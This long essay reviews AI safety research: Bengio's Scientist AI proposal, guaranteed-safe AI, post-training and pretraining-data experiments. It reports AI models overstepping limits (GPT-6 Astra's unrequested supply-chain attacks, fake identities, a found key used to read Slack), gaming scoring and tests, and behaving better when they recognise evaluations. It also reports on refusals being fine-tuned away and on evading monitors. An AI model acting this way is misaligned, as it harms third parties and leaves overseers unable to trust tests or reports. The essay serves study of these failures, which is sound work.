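The motorists illustrate evaluation awareness well, but the believer is a poor illustration of Bengio's own design. The believer would still like to speed and holds back because someone is watching. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), written for Bengio's non-profit LawZero, proposes a system called Scientist AI. That system is supposed to have nothing to gain from speeding.

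The Scientist AI predictor would learn how likely statements are to be true, whereas an ordinary language model learns what people are likely to write. Before training, software would convert most of the raw text into communication acts, which record that a certain source said X at a certain time and place. A record that the Flat Earth Society made some claim about the Earth, for example, is true whether or not the claim is. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements would enter as facts.

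The predictor then has to explain these records. Whenever it explains why someone claimed X, a second component, the Explainer, must include "X is true" among the possible causes, and the predictor must give that statement a probability. This trains the predictor to estimate whether claims are true even in subjects such as history, where few records count as facts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website selling a supplement claims it cures colds. Before seeing the claim, the predictor gives it a 50 per cent probability of being true. Sellers make such claims 90 per cent of the time when they are true and 80 per cent of the time when they are false, so seeing the claim raises the probability only to 53 per cent. Then a trial finds no benefit, which would happen 10 per cent of the time if the supplement worked and 90 per cent of the time if it did not. The probability falls to 11 per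 cent. A model that had learned to imitate sellers' websites would still make the claim more than 80 per cent of the time.

This calculation is Bayes' rule, which uses evidence to update a starting probability (the prior) to a new one (the posterior). Scientist AI is trained to minimize a penalty that equals zero only when every answer matches the posterior for a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on the effects the answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor, and a real one could only approximate the posterior, because nobody can compute it exactly at this scale.

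Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the software that would sort the records, but they do not supply the software itself. The labels also do not guarantee that the predictor learns what "true" means. It might learn to read "X is true" as "respectable sources say X". Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because that meaning explains more of the data, but they treat this as an assumption and suggest testing it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They also concede that a predictor could have knowledge it never puts into words. The summary of an earlier talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes the more modest claim that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

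### Keeping consequences out of training

A prediction can affect whether it comes true. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A developer that rewarded the system whenever its published forecasts came true would unintentionally favour versions that bring about what they forecast.

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with a requirement they call consequence invariance. The training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among saved versions of the model must not depend on the effects of the predictor's answers on the world. The predictor can still learn to forecast how depositors would react to its forecast, but training does not reward it for one reaction over another. If the bank fails, the developer can add that fact to the dataset for a later training run as an ordinary record.

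The formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, training must treat the correspondingly swapped predictors in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves left or right at random, and published predictions influence the odds. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it towards −5. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist in the real world, which they do not analyse.

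Companies would find the requirement costly. It forbids rewarding answers because users like them or choosing the next version of a predictor based on how the last one did with customers.

### A guardrail for actions, and the return of the agent

Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, would stand between the predictor and the outside world. Before releasing an answer, it would query the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. It would withhold the answer if releasing it raised the log-odds of harm, defined as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, by more than a set threshold. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 3 in 10,000 with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. People choose the harm and the threshold, and an auditor can read both. The scheme assumes that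 withholding an answer is safe, but withholding a warning about a gas leak could cause harm.

The same check could screen the actions of other companies' AI agents, a use LawZero (2026) advertises for the predictor. But BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that this would help only if the companies that run the agents chose to install the predictor.

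A predictor also makes it easy to build a new agent. The agent uses the predictor to estimate how likely each of many possible actions is to achieve a goal, then takes the one most likely to succeed. The agent therefore pursues a goal even though the predictor has none. Robert Wiblin raised this objection in an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, and Bengio replied that the agent would also check whether each action was safe.

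A search through many actions tends to find the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000, an agent that considers 100,000 dangerous actions will find about ten that pass, and may choose one of them if it serves the goal well. Bengio recognises this problem and proposes having the predictor estimate how far each of its answers can be trusted and reject the unreliable ones. He also says the mathematics behind the predictor can be extended to an agent. Bengio and colleagues do not do this in the July paper, which puts the safety of agents built on the predictor outside its scope.

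### What the central theorem proves

The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit even with its guardrail in place. Sort all possible predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

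chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out. As Bengio and colleagues say, the proof is a few lines of algebra once the reader grants that *C* exists. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the case for safety depends on informal arguments that both are small.

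In their argument about *R*, Bengio and colleagues say that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would allow such harm only if it missed the danger in 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. That figure depends on independence, which the theorem does not assume. A predictor that underestimated danger whenever a user sounded calm could make thousands of these errors because of one fault. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors hardly affect a predictor's score.

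On *C*, Bengio and colleagues argue that no training signal points towards harm, so training could find dangerous predictors only by accident. The rarity of dangerous predictors would not be enough to rule them out, since competent predictors are also extremely rare among random networks and training regularly finds them. It finds them because the objective rewards competence but not harm. A sceptic could answer that planning towards a goal might help a network predict well, so that training produces a planner anyway. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner could do serious harm only by repeatedly giving wrong answers about danger, which would worsen its score. To ensure that these errors affect the score, they require training to give a minimum weight to questions about safety.

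The argument also depends on the exact posterior being safe behind the guardrail, which a guardrail that checks one answer at a time does not ensure. Twenty answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5. If the increases added up, the chance of harm would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 23 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system would have to check or assume that this does not happen. They also exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and interactions between several predictors. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

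Testing the design at full scale would be expensive. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, so the test would need its own pretraining run. Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'* reported that LawZero started with about $30 million, and developing a leading system costs many times that. The article also reported that LawZero's early work would build on open-source models. Experiments on adapted models can provide some evidence for the approach, but an adapted model has already learned to imitate unsorted human text, which the design is supposed to prevent.

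Bengio responds to concerns about time and cost by saying that Scientist AI can use the same raw data and most of the same tools as current models. He told 80,000 Hours that building it would not take a decade. He has since told CBS News that LawZero is aiming for results sooner, starting with evidence that a different kind of training can avoid reward hacking. Meanwhile, LawZero's rivals have strong incentives to continue developing their own models.

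### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of designs. Russell and Bengio are both among the authors, so their support for it is not independent of their own proposals. Every system in the family would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. In an AI system that controls an insulin pump (an invented example), they might look like this:

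- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. It would say how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range for whatever is uncertain.
- The *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable, for example that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar must stay below one in a million per day.
- The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure that other people can audit.

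They argue that testing alone cannot provide this much assurance. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They suggest that a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. Even this estimate is generous, because a car that failed exactly that often would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the same test. The inference also no longer holds if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around cars they know are autonomous.

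A formal guarantee has a similar weakness, because it covers only what is in the world model. If the patient starts taking a drug that makes insulin act more strongly than the model allows, the patient may collapse even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating the possible effects where feasible, but a pump designed for every conceivable reaction might never deliver any insulin.

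The specification can be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally and suggest using several specifications at once. This helps if the specifications fail in different ways, but not if they all leave out the same harm. A pump also has few inputs and one main effect, but a general-purpose assistant would need a model of almost everything its users might do with its answers.

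Russell's "red lines" proposal would require developers to prove only that a system will not do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Computer hardware could block any program that lacked such a proof. This approach suits acts that can be defined by what a program does, but it works much less well for another of his examples, advising terrorists on biological weapons, because whether an answer helps a terrorist depends on who is asking and what they already know.

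He also suggests AI systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. They could not lie, and he thinks they would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still very valuable. But they would not replace the agents that companies now sell.

### The defence of post-hoc alignment

Developers can apply post-hoc alignment to models that people already use, whereas none of these designs exists at the scale of a leading model. Post-hoc alignment also improves by trial and error, as users and red teams find failures and developers retrain the model or add filters. Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to show the value of theory, though engineers learned some of that theory from bridges that fell. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

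Trial and error works only on failures that people can see and survive. Suppose a model has 1,000 faults, and each round of testing and retraining removes 90 per cent of those that testers can find. If they can find them all, three rounds leave one. If testers cannot find five of them because those five appear only when the model does not recognise a test, three rounds leave about six, and further rounds will never remove those five. Experiments are needed to measure how many such faults real post-training leaves.

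A designed-in property also needs testing. Russell said that researchers who built a system properly would not have to test it at all, but in the aviation industry, which he holds up as a model, manufacturers test even aircraft they designed using well-understood physics. Bengio and colleagues propose tests in which red teams would search for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none. Evaluators of ordinary models also cannot rule out danger by failing to find it.

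Later training can also undo the safety that earlier training achieved, because every stage changes the same weights. A developer could start with a safe base model, reward it for completing coding tasks by any means, and end up with an unsafe agent. Scientist AI avoids this by excluding such rewards, so a developer could not adopt the design and then finish it with the usual commercial training.

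Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' patches will fail. He objects that even a 1 per cent chance of disaster is unacceptable. By that standard Scientist AI is not acceptable yet either, since nobody has shown that its risk is lower than that. His argument that the stakes justify trying several approaches at once is more convincing. The two approaches are also compatible, because he proposes using his predictor first as a guardrail around agents that other companies have already built. Only the guardrail would then be safe by design, since the agent would still be a finished model under correction.

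### What a proof can show about a system not yet built

A proof about an unbuilt system shows that it would have a certain property if it met certain conditions. This can expose a flaw before anyone pays for a training run, and it shows builders what to worry about. The off-switch calculation, for instance, shows that misplaced certainty could make an obliging machine dangerous. But no proof of this kind can establish that a particular neural network meets the conditions, and establishing this is most of the difficulty with neural networks.

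Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who do not believe that *C* is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor becomes safe in the limit. Every real training run stops short of that limit, and they leave quantifying the remaining error to future work.

An outsider could check some of the conditions more easily than others. An inspector with the training code and records could see whether the developer had rewarded answers for pleasing users. But Bengio and colleagues say that the formal version of consequence invariance is difficult to test or certify from a model's behaviour alone. An inspector would need to see how the developer trained the predictor, and the developer currently decides who has access to that information.

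## Experiments on safety training applied after pretraining

Researchers can measure what post-training does to existing models, but they cannot yet do the same for the designs that Russell and Bengio propose. Experiments show that post-training can make known kinds of bad behaviour much rarer. The results are less encouraging for failures that nobody thought to test for, and for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

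### What the training objective does to a base model

A base model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. If someone asks it how to make a poison, both a recipe and a refusal may have a real chance of appearing, because the pretraining text contained both. Post-training changes these probabilities. In the standard version, the developer assigns each answer *y* a reward, *r*(*y*), and adjusts the model to maximise

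expected reward − β × divergence from the base model

The divergence is the average of ln(new probability ÷ base probability) over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as the model moves away from the base. The number β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers include this penalty because a model trained only to maximize an imperfect reward may end up giving answers that score well but are useless.

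The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

new probability of *y* = base probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) ÷ *Z*

Here *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base model answers a certain prompt harmfully 10 per cent of the time, and the reward is 0 for harmless answers and −5β for the harmful one. Multiplying 10 per cent by exp(−5), about 0.0067, gives 0.067 per cent. The harmless answers keep their 90 per cent, so after rescaling the chance of the harmful answer is 0.067 ÷ 90.067, or about 0.075 per cent. Training has made the harmful answer much rarer, but the model would still give it roughly 750 times in a million such prompts.

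Removing the remaining chance of a harmful answer would lower the model's score. The base model scores −0.5β on the objective, and the best model scores −0.1046β. A model that never gives the harmful answer scores −0.1054β, because the extra divergence needed to remove that last chance lowers the score by more than the extra reward raises it.

The number of harmful answers that remain depends on the size of the penalty and on the base model. The formula gives these numbers of harmful answers per million prompts:

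| Reward lower by | Base probability 10% | Base probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2β | 14,800 | 135 |
| 5β | 750 | 7 |
| 10β | 5 | 0.05 |

A developer can therefore get a safer model by penalising harm more heavily or by starting from a base model that is less likely to cause it. Safety pretraining aims to produce such a base model.

Current training follows this formula only loosely. Developers usually measure divergence from a model that has already learned to copy example answers, instead of from the raw base model. Some drop the divergence penalty altogether. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so in *DAPO*, a recipe for training models to reason at length, because such models have to diverge far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the probability of a harmful answer can in principle fall to zero, but there is also no penalty to limit how far a faulty reward can change the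 model. When the model is an agent, the "answer" is a long series of actions, and a reward for finishing the task can favour shortcuts the designers did not intend.

The formula also treats each prompt separately and assumes that the developer has set the right reward for all of them. But one set of weights handles every prompt, and the developer can train on only a tiny fraction of the situations that users will create. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes how the company tries to cover the rest. OpenAI teaches the model its behaviour specification through many varied examples and penalises cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they turn up in other training tasks. The formula cannot predict whether the model will apply those lessons in new situations.

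### Refusals that go only a few words deep

An early experiment suggested that the effects of safety training could be very superficial. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their base models one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). On harmful requests, the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of the reply. After that, the chat model continued the text much as the base model would have.

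Qi and colleagues then took base models with no safety training and made their replies begin with a refusal. When replies had to start with "I cannot", the base version of Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers about 16 per cent of the time, down from 69 per cent, so the opening words alone reproduced much of the effect of safety training. The training objective helps to explain this. It rewards refusals and penalises divergence from the base model, and a model that changes only its opening words can earn most of the reward while diverging little.

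This makes the protection easy to lose. Qi and colleagues found that a small amount of further training on harmful examples could undo most of a model's refusals, and that the largest changes again came in the first few tokens. They also tried two repairs, and both made the models more robust in their tests. One trained the model on replies that begin badly and then turn into refusals, so that it learned to recover partway through. The other limited how far later training could change the opening tokens.

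Those models are more than two years old, and developers have since put far more effort into this kind of training. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers, then tests them against other attackers that it kept out of training. One such threat is prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions meant to redirect an agent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks in an internal test, compared with 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18.

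The remaining failures matter when an attacker can keep trying. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder set of attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. These results show that newer training works better against attacks, but not whether it reaches deeper into the model's replies than Llama 2's did, because OpenAI didn't measure where in a reply the training had an effect.

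### Deliberative alignment and models that recognise tests

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts, which should in theory help it in situations its training did not cover. In September 2025 OpenAI tested the method with Apollo Research, an organisation that examines models for deception. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information from the user.

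*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 26 evaluations that differed from the training situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. This roughly thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is much larger than one would expect from a model that had only learned to open its replies with a refusal.

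But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues altered the reasoning to check whether this affected behaviour. The models took covert actions less often when their reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. The researchers concluded that evaluation awareness might account for part of the improvement.

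A simple calculation shows how much recognising tests could lower the measured rate of covert actions. Suppose a model takes no covert action when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *a* of test runs, and takes one in a share *u* of the others. The tester measures a rate of (1 − *a*) × *u*. In ordinary use there is no test to recognise, so the true rate is *u*. If *u* stays at 15 per cent while *a* rises from 15 to 60 per cent, the measured rate falls from about 13 per cent to 6 per cent, although the rate in ordinary use is unchanged.

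Awareness of being tested could explain the whole fall in o3's rate only if the model had recognised about 97 per cent of the tests. That seems unlikely for a model of that generation, so the training probably changed o3's behaviour. But nobody can say by how much, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

The problem has since become worse. Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days. In one test, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taken at face value, this is an even larger improvement than the one in the 2025 experiment. But in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6 per cent at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo told OpenAI that, given this and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour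 were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed still more signs of being aware that it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment, because he expects test results to become more misleading over time. He is right if this awareness makes models behave better during tests, as it did for o3 and o4-mini.

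Testers have tried to make their tests harder for models to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a tool that simulates realistic deployments of a model, such as work inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish these simulations from records of real use. They still list evaluation awareness as a limitation, and the next generation of models may be able to tell the difference.

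### Automated researchers against ten known failures

The strongest evidence for post-training comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it.

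The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. Each read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and then trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, for about 30 minutes on one chip. It had to finish the paper before it saw any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program did the scoring.

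That program made it hard for superficial fixes to be mistaken for real ones. It used three to five benchmarks for each failure, and on each benchmark it measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

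The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. In every case the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries over several turns to draw bad behaviour out of another. The Petri result is especially useful because Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to choose those methods.

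For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents' method closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. This does not show that the agents had better ideas, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the researchers could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

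Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a leading developer would do. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that model's alignment score under Petri to 65 per cent using around 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 per cent. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested, so test awareness, at least the visible kind, should not explain the gain.

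If these results hold up, correcting a known failure is cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Even a developer that bears little of the harm it causes has little reason to skip a fix this cheap. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models can do safety research, but Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so others can repeat the work on the small models.

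The fixes were often partial, however. In two runs against sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. A method the agents tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise, so the quality of a fix depends on how varied the tests are. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would last through the extensive further training on other tasks that developers do to make agents more capable.

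The study also leaves out failures that are hard to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Even without trying to deceive anyone, automated researchers could then produce a convincing safety case with serious errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues accept this concern and chose measurable failures partly because of it, but they still caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

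### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated cyber exercise

A month later, AISI published a much less favourable result about a finished commercial model, GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's public release, AISI had given it difficult cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Earlier attempts at the exercises had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool's responses, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

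In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets lay outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but AISI ran fewer tests on it.

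OpenAI's own tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in the software around them. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, Sol tried to get round a warning or an access barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol.

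Both sets of results can be correct. Astra's training may have taught it to leave the testing software alone without teaching it the more general rule not to attack anything outside its task. Some of the difference in AISI's results may also come from skill. A supply-chain attack has many steps, so a less capable model could be just as willing to attempt one but finish it less often.

Astra's requests for permission also suggest that its training only partly worked. OpenAI trains the model to get a user's approval before it takes consequential actions. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for approval, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

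The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In an earlier round, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. A developer or customer can prevent most of this behaviour by writing clearer instructions, provided they foresee the problem, but agents are most useful when nobody has to list everything they must not do.

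Evaluation awareness complicates this test too, but here it could have made the model look worse. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure that nobody could get hurt, the 29.2 per cent figure greatly overstates the danger. AISI does not think this settles the matter, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks a situation is fake would be dangerous if it made the same mistake.

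AISI chose exercises that would provoke this behaviour and switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block it. The 29.2 per cent therefore does not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. The result does show that a model can improve on most of its developer's alignment tests while becoming more dangerous in a situation those tests did not cover. The problem also extends beyond Astra. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

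### From test results to behaviour in use

A test without failures can establish an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations like the test. When Apollo told Astra that inaccurate data would cause harm, the model falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate under those conditions is very likely below 3 in 20,000. But the runs all came from one simulated task, so they are very weak evidence of what Astra would do with a company's accounts. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere.

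Tests based on real work are more informative. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and replayed the last step of each with Astra and with Sol, using a simulator in place of the tools. An automated monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, and flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap that large would almost never occur.

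Even in this test, Astra's rate would amount to about 630 serious flags per million tasks. In one case, Astra found a secret key inside a running service and used the key to read Slack messages, although the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol, despite doing better overall.

The replays were fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of runs and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary coding work at OpenAI.

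It is weaker evidence about the absolute rate and about other users. OpenAI warns that outside customers use the model differently from OpenAI's staff. It also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and that the model can sometimes evade monitors when told to. The monitor may therefore have missed some cases.

The situations that lead to the worst failures are also rare in ordinary work. In 2026 several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing had given it no warning of misalignment that severe, and that it could not find a single root cause. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. AISI likewise based its Astra simulation on attacks that had already happened. Such tests can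 catch a repeat of a known failure, and the automated researchers' results suggest that developers could then correct it quickly. But someone has to discover each new kind of failure first, and AISI calls finding such failures before they happen an urgent and unsolved problem.

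## Experiments on safety built into pretraining

A developer can also change the pretraining corpus, so that a model never picks up harmful tendencies or learns something better first. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023 with models of about 100 million weights, conditioning pretraining on scores for how well each text matched human preferences. The resulting models wrote less toxic text than models corrected afterwards by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Researchers have since worked with models up to 70 times larger and have tried five main changes:

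- Filtering removes harmful documents, so that the model never learns what they contain.
- Rewriting keeps the information but adds context, so that the model learns about a danger together with the reasons to avoid it.
- Tagging leaves harmful text in place and marks it with a warning, so that the model learns to recognise it.
- Adding text about well-behaved AI systems teaches the model to expect good conduct from an AI assistant.
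- Inserting a short safety judgement after each passage teaches the model to check what it has just written.

### Knowledge the model never had

Filtering works best on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text relevant to biological weapons. A program first kept any document containing fewer than two words from a list that included terms such as "pathogen". A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those that looked dangerous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed words, about 8 per cent of the pretraining corpus.

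The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions on virology and laboratory methods, which are related to weapons work but fairly harmless in themselves. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options side by side. On unrelated subjects, they scored about as well as the unfiltered model.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about the forbidden topics. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier post-training safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly disabled it, but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

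This is the clearest advantage any experiment has found for early safety measures over late ones, but it isn't permanent. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect the training data to be harder to get, since the question set and its documents cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an agent that can search the web could recover much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied passages this way, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone, but no defense tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right passage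 can also read it without a model's help.

A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a biology database for vetted users only. This would help vaccine researchers, who need many of the same facts as weapon makers.

### When removing harmful text makes a model less safe

Filtering did much worse against a general willingness to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored 600 billion tokens of web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, using classifiers trained on labels from GPT-4. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote much of the harmful text, producing 100 billion tokens of new material. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst documents became dialogues in which an assistant refuses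 a request, and articles explaining why the harmful behaviour is wrong.

The researchers also scattered a warning marker through the harmful text that remained. When the finished model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. The marker therefore protects much less if the person running the model switches SafeBeam off.

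All the models had 1.7 billion weights and went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. At that point almost none of them complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared after a short round of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contained nothing harmful:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
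| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, where the least safe base model was the one trained only on safe data. The papers share several researchers and use the same datasets, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

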